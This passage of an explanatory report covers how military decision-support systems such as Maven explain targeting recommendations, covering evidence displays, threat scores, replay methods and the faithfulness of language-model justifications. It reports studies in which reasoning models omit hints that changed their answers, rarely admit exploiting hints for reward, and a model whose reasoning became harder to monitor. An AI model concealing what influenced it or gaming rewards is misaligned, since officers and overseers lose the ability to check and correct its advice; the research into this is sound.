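# Explaining AI-generated recommendations to human operators in high-stakes military decisions

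## What does a military decision-support system recommend, and why can its advice be hard to follow?

A military decision-support system is software that analyses information and recommends a decision, which a person may accept or reject. It might recommend treating a shape in a drone video as a tank, striking one missile launcher before another, or sending a brigade over the northern bridge rather than the southern one. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), a paper on military uses of AI, traces such software to the 1970s, when it used intricate decision trees. Newer systems use machine learning, in which a computer derives its rules from examples, and staff often cannot follow how it reached its advice.

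*Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a study the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) commissioned from the researcher Arthur Holland Michel, uses the term "decision-support system" a little more broadly, to include tools that only display or organise information as well as those that propose something. It distinguishes both from autonomous weapons, which select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. With a decision-support system, a person still decides, but this protects people only if the person can tell good advice from bad. Many designers hope to make this possible with an explanation, meaning information that shows a person why the system made a particular recommendation.

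### From sensor data to a decision

The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps rehearses the whole process from detecting a target to striking it in an exercise series called Scarlet Dragon. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how soldiers find possible targets, identify and locate them, filter them down to the lawful and valid ones, prioritise those, assign them to firing units and fire. Planned targeting can take weeks or months, while air defence allows only seconds. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, see possible uses for software at every stage of targeting, and the kind of advice changes from one stage to the next.

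Early on, the system's advice identifies objects. A computer-vision model compares an object in an image with the labelled examples from its training and labels it, for example, as an armoured vehicle. An analyst can check that label against the image or against data from a second sensor.

Ranking targets adds a judgement about their relative worth, such as whether a launcher should come before a radar. The order depends on what the commander is trying to achieve, so two officers can agree about every object on the list and still disagree about the order. Resource allocation then matches each target to a means of attacking it, such as a particular aircraft or artillery battery. Much of this is arithmetic about distance, fuel and time.

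The largest recommendation a decision-support system makes is a course of action, a complete option for carrying out a mission. The staff compares it with other options before the commander chooses. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) proposes software that tests the options in a simulated wargame and compares them by probability of success, estimated damage and reliability.

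These kinds of advice can arrive in one message. The ICRC gives the example of a system that reports, with 85 per cent confidence, that a vehicle is an enemy battle tank and a threat, and adds that the best course of action is a strike with long-range artillery. The 85 per cent applies to the identification. The message gives no confidence level for the artillery recommendation, which is harder to check. CSET, the Georgetown University centre that published Probasco's study, distinguishes predictions based on physical laws from predictions about how people will interact. Physical laws can be used to predict how far a shell flies, but what the enemy will do after it lands is a prediction about people, and in the centre's view nobody has accurate models or directly observed data for that.

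### The Maven Smart System

The Maven Smart System is already in use, and a fair amount about it is now public, but its name causes some confusion. Project Maven is a Pentagon programme that began in 2017 by labelling objects in drone video. Google worked on it early but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data-integration company Palantir took over as the main industry partner. Breaking Defense (2025) distinguishes NGA Maven, an image-analysis tool of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, from the Maven Smart System, the platform where staff see such results alongside other information and act on them.

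Maven has moved beyond the experimental stage. In March 2026, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that it become a program of record, a formally approved programme with its own place in the Pentagon's budget, according to a Reuters report in Newsmax, *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026). Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, reports that a licence has covered every Marine command, including the reserves, since October. US forces also used Maven to find targets in the 2026 war with Iran.

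*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, by Matt Mande and Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes what a Maven user sees, based on public demonstrations, interviews and unpublished Palantir documents. The screen is a map that combines drone video, satellite images, radar, signals intelligence and documents. US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024. When a computer-vision model detects a possible target in live video, a yellow box appears around it, and a person can confirm or correct the label. The user can then select the target, and an algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or guns within reach. The user can compare these options by time to strike, distance and fuel, then order the strike and watch the result on the same screen. Probasco adds that the software passes each request through the chain of command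 for approval, and changes its interface and restricts its data according to the user's role and clearance.

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, have extended the system towards whole plans. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the geospatial agency, told the journalist Katrina Manson that these models help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and develop possible courses of action. In a 2023 Palantir demonstration, an analyst types questions in ordinary English, receives proposed courses of action and sends parts of one forward through the same window. The scenario was illustrative, and there is no public information on how closely the fielded tools resemble it. The platform has since also moved beyond targeting. ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* reports that the Pentagon's AI chief described uses in logistics, force disposition, and modelling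 and simulation.

Some of this advice comes with its reasons on the screen. If the software ranks one aircraft above another, an officer can see roughly why from the minutes, distance and fuel. For the yellow box, however, CSIS describes people validating the labels but mentions no display of what in the image led the model to draw the box. Secrecy may explain the gap, since much about the system remains classified. In DVIDS's *The Brain of the Battlefield*, the US Army's V Corps likens Maven to a "digital spotter", but a human spotter can explain what he saw when asked.

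CSIS also holds that the system speeds up targeting without any loss of rigour or judgement, but its evidence is about speed. In Scarlet Dragon, a targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of the cell of more than 2,000 that had served the 2003 invasion of Iraq. This comparison does not measure how many of the machine's suggestions were wrong, or how many of those the 20 people caught.

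### Three causes of difficulty

A system's advice can be hard to follow because sometimes nobody can read the computation behind it. Older systems follow rules that a programmer wrote. The ICRC mentions a tool that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. The formula is short, and the same inputs always produce the same answer. A machine-learning model that identifies missiles in images has no such formula. Training adjusts a very large number of internal values until the model's answers match the labels on the example images. The model then scores each new object by how well it fits the learned pattern. An engineer can print out every value and still not learn which feature of the image decided the score. The ICRC partly attributes this difficulty to randomness, because such models may produce different outputs for the same input. Randomness probably matters less than this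 suggests, since engineers can usually switch it off and the model is still no easier to read.

The volume of data would also make recommendations hard to follow, even if every step were simple arithmetic. The chief technology officer of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to look through a single day of the company's images. Software that condenses this much material into a recommendation is designed to draw on more than its users can look at. The ICRC worries in particular about systems that merge several analyses into one output. A different person once handled each step and could object to it, but now the user has to decide whether to trust the combined result. Time pressure makes this worse. Probasco reports that Army leaders hope firing units will one day choose or dismiss a thousand targets in an hour. If 20 people shared that work evenly,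 each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's attention, which is too little time to read a complete list of the data behind the target.

Sometimes staff understand what the system proposes but think it is a mistake because it contradicts their training. The standard example comes from the board game Go. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by DeepMind, played a five-game match in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of his generation. AlphaGo had a learned policy, meaning a rule for choosing an action in each situation. One neural network, trained on the games of strong human players, suggested plausible moves; another estimated who was winning; and a search evaluated possible continuations. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, at a stage when players learn to prefer the third and fourth. Professional commentators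 at first thought the move was an error, and Lee took more than ten minutes to reply. DeepMind's team later reported that AlphaGo had put the chance of a human playing the move at about one in ten thousand, but the search had picked it anyway. The stone proved useful much later in the game, which AlphaGo won.

The commentators had difficulty understanding the move because its merit depended on what would happen many turns later, and everything they had learned counted against it. Reading the network's internal values would not have helped them much, and neither would more time with the data, since the whole position is visible on a Go board. A commander whose software proposes attacking across the worst ground on the map would be in a similar position, and some writers argue that plans of this kind cannot be explained in advance at all.

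A strange move can also be a bad one. In the fourth game, AlphaGo responded badly to an unexpected move by Lee, then played a series of moves that were as odd as move 37 but bad, and it lost. Spectators at the time had little basis for telling the good strange moves from the bad ones. Military recommendations can be even harder to judge, because Go has fixed rules and a result within hours, while military decisions often have neither.

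### Who needs an explanation, and for what

Several people handle a recommendation between the sensor and the strike, and they do not need the same thing from an explanation.

An intelligence analyst checks facts, such as whether there is a vehicle in the box, how old the image is, and whether data from another sensor match. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (2026), written with the Brazilian armed forces in mind, calls for roughly this kind of explanation. Every recommendation would carry a justification that a person can trace back to the data sources. This works well for the analyst but is less useful to anyone whose question goes beyond the sources.

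The legal adviser must assess whether the attack would be lawful, including whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. The ICRC insists that, under the laws of war, a human being must make that judgement. A confidence score cannot replace it, and relying on a single system's output is unlikely to be enough, so the adviser needs to know what the system assumed. For instance, a model that has learned to associate rifles with fighters may mistake an armed police officer for one, and the score will not reveal the error.

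A commander needs to compare options before choosing one. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* calls for software that justifies each predicted outcome and indicates the phase of the operation in which an advantage or a weakness appears. Comparing options also involves counterfactuals, which are statements of what the system would have recommended, or what would have happened, if a stated fact or choice had been different. An example of the first kind is "with the southern bridge intact, the advice would have been to cross there". A simulated demonstration addresses the second kind by running a model of the battle under different choices and showing a person the likely outcome of each.

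The investigator comes last and has to reconstruct what happened. Armies routinely do this in an after-action review, a structured discussion of what the unit planned, what happened and why. After a strike that killed the wrong people, the inquiry may be a legal one. If the record is good enough, an investigator can use replay, which means rerunning the system's decision on the recorded situation, usually with one or more facts changed. Investigators depend more than anyone else on fidelity, the degree to which an explanation matches what actually produced the recommendation. A made-up reason may do an analyst no harm if the identification was correct, but it will lead an investigator to blame the wrong component or the wrong officer.

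Maven already fits its display to the user's role, so one platform could in principle give each of these people a different explanation.

### Right and wrong advice, accepted and rejected

Whoever receives the advice, there are four ways it can turn out.

| | The person accepts | The person rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **The advice is right** | Sound advice takes effect | Sound advice goes to waste (possible algorithm aversion) |
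| **The advice is wrong** | The error takes effect (possible automation bias) | The person stops the error |

Automation bias means following a machine's wrong advice when the person could have known it was wrong. An officer who approves a false target shows automation bias only if some available evidence contradicted it. Algorithm aversion means rejecting a machine's advice when it is right, or rejecting it more readily than the same advice from a person. Calibrated reliance means accepting advice when it is likely to be right and rejecting it when it is likely to be wrong.

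An identification is simple to judge as right or wrong, because the vehicle either was a tank or was not. A recommended course of action is harder to judge, because it is right only if it is better than the alternatives, which were never tried. A plan can succeed even though another would have led to fewer deaths, and a sound plan can fail through bad luck.

An explanation can shift users' decisions between the cells of this table in two ways. In an invented example, a system makes 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right, and users accept 70 per cent of the right ones and 70 per cent of the wrong ones. A persuasive explanation makes all the advice more convincing and raises both rates to 90 per cent. An informative explanation also raises acceptance of the right advice to 90 per cent, but cuts acceptance of the wrong advice to 30 per cent.

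| | Right, accepted | Right, rejected | Wrong, accepted | Wrong, rejected | Handled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 56 | 24 | 14 | 6 | 62 |
| Persuasive explanation | 72 | 8 | 18 | 2 | 74 |
| Informative explanation | 72 | 8 | 6 | 14 | 86 |

The persuasive explanation raises the total from 62 to 74 because users agree more often with a system that is usually right. They have not become better at telling good advice from bad, and accepting everything unread would have scored 80. The number of errors that take effect also rises from 14 to 18. This trade-off may be acceptable for film suggestions, but if each recommendation is a building to bomb, the four extra errors may outweigh the sixteen extra pieces of good advice that users accept.

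Researchers on explanation have not always separated these aims. The survey *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) collects definitions from the field. Under one definition, explanations should make a system's decisions trusted and easy to understand, which the persuasive row of the table would satisfy. Under another, they should help people notice when a recommendation may be incorrect, which only the informative row does.

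Language models make the problem worse because they write so well. CSET warns commanders that such models can present false information confidently, fabricate justifications and make users more willing to accept a mistaken recommendation. A fabricated justification does not reflect how the model reached its recommendation, but it may still be the most convincing text on the screen. A high rate of agreement between staff and software is therefore poor evidence that the explanations work. To test them, an experimenter has to mix wrong advice with correct advice and count how much of each people accept.

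## Can listed evidence or a written justification show why a system made its recommendation?

The simplest way to explain a recommendation is to list the evidence behind it. Systems that include a language model can also produce a written justification in ordinary English. If the software's arithmetic is simple enough, a list of evidence can show exactly what affected the result, although the result may still be wrong. A written justification is easier to read but less reliable, because the model may have made it up.

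### What an evidence display contains

The most basic element is a link from a statement to the report, image or intercept that supports it. If the software reports that a radar is operating near a village, an analyst can open the intercept and see who recorded it and when. This helps the analyst catch invented and outdated sources. The link does not show that the intercept affected the recommendation, because software can attach links after computing the result.

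Many displays add a confidence figure, such as a 73 per cent chance that an aircraft is hostile. The figure is useful only if about 73 of every 100 aircraft given that rating turn out to be hostile. Engineers can check this against past cases, but a figure that was accurate in peacetime exercises may be badly wrong in a war, when everyone behaves differently.

Feature attribution assigns each input a share of the result. It is the only one of these elements that addresses why the software gave this answer rather than another.

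### A threat score, worked through

Suppose a warship's software scores how likely an approaching aircraft is to be hostile. The score is the natural logarithm of the odds (the chance that the aircraft is hostile divided by the chance that it is not), known as the log-odds. Zero means an even chance, and a positive score means the aircraft is more likely hostile than not. Log-odds are useful because each piece of evidence adds to the score or subtracts from it.

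| Input | Contribution to the log-odds |
|---|---|
| Baseline, before any evidence about this aircraft | −1.0 |
| Emitter match: its radar signal resembles an enemy fighter's | +2.0 |
| Speed | +0.8 |
| Route | +0.7 |
| Transponder reply: it answers as a civilian aircraft would | −1.5 |
| **Total** | **+1.0** |

The software converts log-odds L into a probability using the formula 1 / (1 + e^−L). A total of 1.0 gives a probability of 0.73. Without the emitter match, the total would be −1.0 and the probability 0.27.

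This shows the officer that speed, route and transponder reply cancel out exactly, so the case for treating the aircraft as hostile depends entirely on the emitter match. An officer with 30 seconds to spare should use them to check that match, for example by asking whether any civilian aircraft carries a similar radar.

The attribution here has perfect fidelity because the five numbers are the calculation. A neural network has no such list of numbers. It might give the emitter match great weight when the transponder is silent and hardly any when the transponder replies, so there is no single correct way to divide the score between the two. A common solution, the Shapley value, adds the inputs one at a time in every possible order and averages the difference each one makes. The shares still add up to the score, but they summarise the network's behaviour rather than record its steps, and another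 method may divide the same score differently. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Decision Support*, MIT Lincoln Laboratory's outline of its research for the US Air Force, calls current explanation techniques in general "untrustworthy".

### What the display leaves out

Even a perfectly faithful attribution can mislead. Suppose that the +2.0 for the emitter match came from two reports worth +1.0 each, one from a patrol aircraft and one from an allied headquarters. If the headquarters was only relaying the aircraft's report, the software has counted one observation twice. Counting it once lowers the total to 0.0 and the probability to 0.50. The display accurately shows what the software did, but the officer sees two reports that agree and feels surer than the evidence allows.

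Adding up log-odds is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent, and the total doesn't show whether they are. Independence here means that, among hostile aircraft and among harmless ones, each piece is equally common whether or not the others are present. Reports that share a source break this rule. Speed and route could break it too, if airliners in that corridor normally fly fast. To find a shared source, an analyst has to trace each report back to whoever made the original observation, and a link to the document that the software read is often not enough for that.

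The baseline deserves as much scrutiny as the evidence. A value of −1.0 is correct only if about 27 per cent of such aircraft are hostile. In airspace where one aircraft in a hundred is hostile, the baseline would be about −4.6, and the same four pieces of evidence would give a 7 per cent probability that the aircraft is hostile. An officer who sees only the final percentage cannot tell which baseline the software used.

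Attribution also covers only the inputs the software received. If the software had no access to the airline timetable, the table will not show that a scheduled flight is due on this route now.

### How much explanation a screen should carry

Sources, shares, baselines and warnings about missing data would fill several screens, but a person deciding in seconds can read perhaps two lines. Air traffic controllers have a similar problem. *Construal Level Theory (CLT) for designing explanation interfaces in operational contexts* describes an assistant called ISA, which suggests the order in which aircraft should land and take off at single-runway airports. ISA explains each change to the order in writing at several levels of detail, and the controller opens as many as needed. According to the psychological theory in the title, people think about distant things in general terms and near things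 in detail. Designers can use the theory to sort information into levels, but it doesn't specify how the screen should look.

On the warship, the top level might read "hostile, 73 per cent, mainly because of the emitter match", with the table below it and the original reports at the bottom. This arrangement seems sensible, except that the evidence of the shared source behind the double-counted report would be at the lowest level, which a hurried officer will probably never open. A designer who uses levels should therefore move serious warnings to the top, even when they arise from details lower down.

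Adding an explanation also does not guarantee a benefit. Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues (2025), who work on air traffic management, observe that researchers have often designed explanations by intuition, and that the results compared poorly with giving no explanation. They recommend starting from what users need. Only experiments with soldiers can show whether a given display improves soldiers' decisions.

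### Why a written justification may not be the real reason

A language model can condense the evidence on a crowded screen into a short paragraph. It writes that paragraph a small piece at a time, and each piece depends on all the text before it, including the user's question, any attached documents and the model's own words so far. If an officer asks for a justification after the model has recommended a strike, that text already includes the recommendation, so the model writes what would plausibly come next, which is an argument for a strike. The argument doesn't have to match the computation that led to the recommendation.

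Developers have trained newer models, known as reasoning models, to write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, called a chain of thought, is more promising as an explanation because the final answer depends partly on it. However, anything else in the file can also affect the answer directly, and may do so without appearing in the reasoning.

For example, suppose a file on a building contains 40 documents, including a note recording a general's belief that the building is a headquarters. The model recommends a strike and cites radio traffic and vehicle tracks. Both are in the file and support the claim that the building is a headquarters. Yet without the general's note, the model would have recommended another day of surveillance. An analyst who opened every cited source would find nothing wrong, but the justification would still have low fidelity because it omits the note that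 changed the recommendation.

### What the hint studies found

Researchers have tested for this kind of omission with planted hints. *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (Chen et al., 2025), from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, used multiple-choice questions from two standard collections. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes the design and repeats it on a larger scale. The experimenter asks a model a question, then asks it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint evidently caused the switch. The experimenter then checks whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

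In the Anthropic study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25 per cent of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that included it, so a long, careful-looking explanation was not a sign of completeness. Training that rewarded models only for their final answers improved disclosure modestly before the gains levelled off. When such training taught models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time. *Faithful Action-unit Causal Reasoning for Counterfactually Faithful Emotion Explanations* (2026) cites the RFEval benchmark for the related finding that similar training can make reasoning less faithful while accuracy stays the same.

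Young gave 498 questions to 12 models with publicly available weights, using six kinds of hint that pointed to wrong answers. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 of 41,832 runs. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent across models and varied just as widely across kinds of hint.

| The hint | Acknowledged in the reasoning |
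|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question lists this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer from the key without authorisation | 79.4% |

The sixth hint, which only reordered the options, changed too few answers to be useful. The two hints at the top of the table most resemble the material in military staff files, which are full of senior officers' opinions and the unit's own earlier assessments. This is an inference from exam questions, but it is a reason to examine those documents closely.

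The percentages are not very reliable. Young also scored the same cases with a method that searched for keywords and sent the unclear ones to three other language models. That method gave an overall rate of 82.6 per cent, and a rate of 97.3 per cent for the professor hint instead of 53.9. The keyword search counted any mention of the professor, while the judge had to decide whether the reasoning depended on him. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent in this study and 39 per cent in Anthropic's, a difference Young attributes to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. None of these numbers can be assumed to hold for a targeting system, but both studies show that models often leave out an influence that changed their answer.

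One of Young's secondary results may matter more to military users than the main one. A word search found some acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought, but in only about 28.6 per cent of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young interprets the gap as systematic suppression, but it may also arise because developers train models to give short, tidy answers that leave out much of the reasoning. Either way, a display that shows only the final answer omits most of the disclosures that the model wrote down.

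It is unclear whether larger models will solve the problem. Young found almost no relationship between a model's size and how often it acknowledged hints. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) reports that larger models did better on a different test, in which models had to edit a text so that their own answer to it would change. Each doubling in size was associated with a success rate about 12 percentage points higher. These results are compatible because a model may be good at finding an edit that changes its answer and still not mention what influenced the original answer.

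### Is an incomplete reason a false one?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to how researchers interpret hint studies. A model's computation is spread over a vast number of internal values, so any paragraph about it has to leave things out. In their view, reasoning text that doesn't mention a hint may therefore be incomplete without being unfaithful.

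They support this with experiments on three small models. Under the usual hint test, at least 80 per cent of the reasoning texts counted as unfaithful. They then replaced the reasoning in those texts with three dots. This changed the answer in more than 20 per cent of cases in many settings, and in 60 per cent in one setting, so some of the supposedly unfaithful text had influenced the answer. They also generated 128 responses to each question and estimated the chance that at least one response in a batch would mention the hint. With the professor hint and batches of 16, the chance was close to 90 per cent for one model but below 50 per cent for the other two. For hints hidden in metadata or in visual markers, larger batches made little difference.

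Their argument is a good correction to the claim that chains of thought are worthless as explanations, but it is less reassuring for an officer who reads only one response. If each response has a 10 per cent chance of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 mentions it is 1 − 0.9^16, or about 81 per cent, but a single response will omit it nine times out of ten. If the omitted fact is the one that tipped the recommendation towards a strike, it makes little practical difference whether the justification is called incomplete or unfaithful. The argument is more useful as a reason for staff to ask for the advice more than once.

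### Reasoning that is becoming harder to monitor

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and stated that its "monitorability" had decreased from the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability is how well someone can detect what a model is doing by reading its reasoning. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's documentation, which calls the decrease "substantial". OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that the findings come largely from tests in which the company instructed the model to avoid detection, and that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to violate safety and security restrictions.

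The announcement undermines an assumption that military buyers might easily make, that each new model will explain its reasoning at least as well as the last. The evidence is indirect, because monitorability is not the same as fidelity, and a test for concealed misbehaviour differs from a threat assessment. According to Fortune (2026), Astra's use of looped Transformers alarmed several safety experts. This design passes data through the same network layers repeatedly, so the model can do more of its work without writing anything down. The experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the design further, until nobody can read a model's reasoning steps at all.

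It is unclear how directly this applies to Maven. CSIS reports that Claude models have powered Maven's language features, and that in 2026, after a contract dispute, the Pentagon moved to make its suppliers remove Claude. OpenAI and other companies have agreed to provide models on classified networks, but it remained unclear which models, if any, would become available in Maven.

### A test that staff can run

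Staff can find out whether a cited source mattered without access to the model's internal values, if they have time and a saved copy of the file that the model worked from.

1. Open every source that the justification cites. Check that it exists, that it supports the statement and that it is recent enough, then find out who made the original observation.
2. Have the system generate the advice ten times from the unchanged file, and count how often each recommendation appears.
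3. Delete one cited source from a copy of the file, along with any document that repeats it. Start a new session, so that no earlier conversation carries over, and generate the advice ten more times.
4. Compare the counts, then read the new justifications.

Step 2 calls for repeated runs because a language model can give different answers to the same question. If the system recommends a strike in nine of ten runs with the full file and in three of ten after someone deletes an intercept, the intercept probably made a difference, because chance alone would produce a gap that large only about one time in fifty. A fall from nine to seven would be very weak evidence, because chance would produce a gap at least that large more than half the time. If engineers have set the system to give the same answer every time, repeating the same run adds no information, and staff should vary the order of the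 documents instead.

If removing a source leaves the recommendation unchanged, the system could reach it from the rest of the file, but the source may still have carried weight. In the threat score, removing the speed lowers the total from 1.0 to 0.2 and the probability from 0.73 to 0.55. If the software labels everything above 0.50 as hostile, the label stays the same even though the speed raised the probability. Another document may also supply the same information, especially when two reports come from one observer. The test also can't establish whether the recommendation is correct, since a system can be consistently wrong.

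The new justifications are sometimes more informative than the counts. Suppose the system first cited the intercept as its reason for recommending a strike, and now cites the vehicle tracks with equal confidence. Both may have been good reasons from the start, or something else in the file may be producing the recommendation while the model writes whatever argument the remaining documents allow. If a new justification still cites the deleted intercept, either a copy remains somewhere or the model has invented the reference, and staff should not rely on the recommendation until they know which.

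A changed recommendation can also mislead. Deleting any document shortens the file and shifts the rest, which can affect a language model's answer regardless of what the document said. Staff can check for this by deleting an irrelevant document of similar length instead. If the recommendation changes just as often, then a change after deleting the intercept is only weak evidence that the system relied on it.

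The test covers only the sources the justification cites, which is its largest gap. It would have missed the general's note in the earlier example because the model did not mention it. Finding such influences requires systematically removing facts, whether or not the model cited them. Even the short version takes at least 20 runs, plus the time to read them. There is time for that before a planned strike on a building, but not when a missile is incoming. Critics at a hearing in Washington in September 2026 warned that AI targeting may outpace people's ability to authenticate it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

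### What agent-based targeting tools show their users

The newest targeting tools use agents, which are programs built on language models that search databases, run other software and carry out several steps without a new instruction for each. In June 2026 the Pentagon announced a set of these tools called Agent Network, whose contractors include Palantir and a smaller company, Lumbra. According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into "clearly presented options for commanders within seconds". The department says Agent Network does not select or strike targets on its own. MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* lists predictive targeting among the first uses.

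A clearly presented option could be a single line or a full table of evidence with links. Neither the announcement nor Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* mentions source links, confidence figures or reasons. The tools may well have all of these, since press releases don't reliably describe what classified screens show. But the public case for Agent Network rests on speed and the promise that commanders decide, and doesn't specify what information they will have when they do.

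ExecutiveBiz's *Danti Launches New Version of Agentic Intelligence Platform* gives a fuller description of one commercial product. According to the company, its agents compare sources with one another, weigh confidence and mark uncertainty, and operators can question the evidence in a workspace. A cell of US Special Operations Command used the platform in a European exercise, Trojan Footprint 26, with unclassified material such as commercial satellite images and news. On paper, this is much closer to what an analyst needs, but the description comes from the vendor and includes no figures on how often the marked uncertainty was justified or whether the software detects when two news reports rely on the same source.

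Agents make the evidence harder to trace because they pass results to one another. CSIS describes a Palantir example from March 2026 in which Maven received object detections from drone sensors and loaded them into an agent, which then recommended next steps. Unless the agent also examines the video, it relies on a label such as "armoured vehicle". If the object is actually a tractor, the agent can report its reasons accurately and still direct a commander to the wrong target. The evidence list should therefore include a link to the original image.

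*A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* suggests testing a future prototype in a simulated exercise and measuring the share of recommendations that come with a complete chain of evidence back to their sources. This would be a useful minimum, but a system could score 100 per cent with citations that had no effect on its advice. Adding the deletion test would address this weakness.

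Either check requires a record of what each agent read and which model version it used. Agents read live data, so the file behind a recommendation may have changed an hour later, and staff can't repeat the run without that record. A Pentagon intelligence security official not directly involved in Agent Network told Defense One that tracking how every agent performs is already a major challenge, and that governing all of them will be nearly impossible.

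## How can a system find its reasons by replaying a decision with facts changed?

Replaying a decision can reveal reasons that a written justification leaves out. In the earlier example of the file on a building, rerunning the decision with each of the 40 documents removed in turn would have exposed the influence of the general's note.

### Debrief and the simulated fighter pilot

Military simulators contain computer-controlled aircraft meant to behave like human pilots. *Agents that Learn to Explain Themselves* (Johnson, 1994) describes Debrief, a program that explained the decisions of one such aircraft, TacAir-Soar, after each mission. TacAir-Soar followed rules written by programmers, and a typical mission triggered more than 6,000 of them. A printout of those rules would have been perfectly faithful, but few pilots could have used it. Debrief instead looked for the facts whose absence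 would have changed the decision.

1. **Record.** During the mission, Debrief stored each decision that a user might ask about, along with every fact that had changed since the last stored decision.
2. **Restore.** When a user asked about a decision, Debrief rebuilt the situation from those records.
3. **Confirm.** It disconnected the pilot program from the simulator, ran the decision again and checked that the program made the same choice.
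4. **Remove.** It deleted one fact at a time and ran the decision again.
5. **Report.** If the program chose a different action without a fact, Debrief listed that fact as a reason. It could also name the action that the program would have chosen instead.

The check in the third step is needed because Debrief saved the situation only after the pilot program had selected an action, and by then the action might have changed the facts. Testing the removal of facts from the changed situation would have explained a different decision. If the check failed, Debrief went back to the previous situation and looked for a combination of the two situations that led to the original choice.

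In Johnson's main example, a fighter on patrol picks up an unknown aircraft on radar. An E-2C, a plane that scans the airspace for the fighters, confirms that it is hostile, and the fighter intercepts and destroys it. Afterwards the user opens a written summary of the mission, selects the line "I started using my weapons" and asks for the reason. To answer, Debrief reran the decision in seven altered situations, two to establish that the enemy aircraft mattered and five to establish which facts about it mattered. It kept the search short by using each rerun to identify which facts the decision had drawn on, and by skipping tests whose results it could already predict.

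Debrief's answer on the screen began "I started using my weapons because the intercept geometry was selected and", followed by the other reasons. Below them was an action the pilot might have taken in slightly different circumstances, flying towards the other aircraft and closing the distance. The user could then question a reason. When asked why the rules of engagement allowed an attack, Debrief answered that the aircraft was hostile, that the fighter had identified it electronically and that the E-2C had confirmed this. If the E-2C had been wrong, the explanation would still have been faithful, but the user would have known which report to check.

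Johnson showed the explanations to US Naval Reserve fighter pilots and reports that the explanations were extremely helpful for checking the simulated pilot's behaviour and building confidence in it. He gives no figures, and the pilots' confidence does not show that they could have spotted a bad decision. The better argument for Debrief is its fidelity, since it found its reasons by running the program that had made the decision.

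Debrief could miss a reason that depended on something being absent. If the pilot fired partly because no friendly aircraft was nearby, the situation may contain no fact to delete. Programmers could avoid this by storing the absence explicitly, for example as the value "unknown".

### Full Spectrum Command

Ten years later, *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior* (van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso, 2004) used the name "Explainable AI" for part of Full Spectrum Command, a US Army training game. The player is a captain commanding about 120 computer-controlled infantry soldiers in a town. In the after-action review, the player can pause the recording, click on a soldier and choose from five questions about that soldier's platoon. A typical answer is that 2nd platoon's mission is to clear a building by securing the perimeter and then assaulting.

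Van Lent and colleagues credit Debrief as an influence, but their system, Full Spectrum Command, did not rerun decisions with facts changed. They considered Debrief too dependent on Soar, the software architecture behind the simulated pilot. Full Spectrum Command looked up its answers in a log, so it could describe what a platoon was doing but could not explain why the platoon had to secure the perimeter before the assault. Replay would have helped only a little, because the game stored no tactical reason for that order. It could have shown only that the assault does not start until the perimeter is secure.

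Early versions also explained the behaviour of smaller units. The designers removed those explanations, partly to keep captains focused on their platoons and partly because the explanations revealed behaviour that did not match Army doctrine. Exposing such mismatches is one of the main uses of an explanation, so the removal is an awkward precedent. Instructors at Fort Benning used the game to train captains. In a 2003 Army evaluation, which did not test the explanations, 60 per cent of the soldiers rated the game's training value as high.

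In *Explaining Agent Behavior*, Taylor, Knudsen and Holt (2006) raised a different objection to Debrief, that it hindered the performance of the agent it explained. They instead used a separate program that reconstructs the situation from recorded behaviour and design notes. This works with many kinds of agent, but they acknowledge that the explaining program no longer has direct access to the decision.

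### The smallest change that alters the decision

Debrief's removals are one way to ask how little would have to change for the system to choose something else. *Counterfactual States for Atari Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2019) illustrates this question with the video game Space Invaders, where a trained agent moves right on one screen but would shoot on a slightly altered one.

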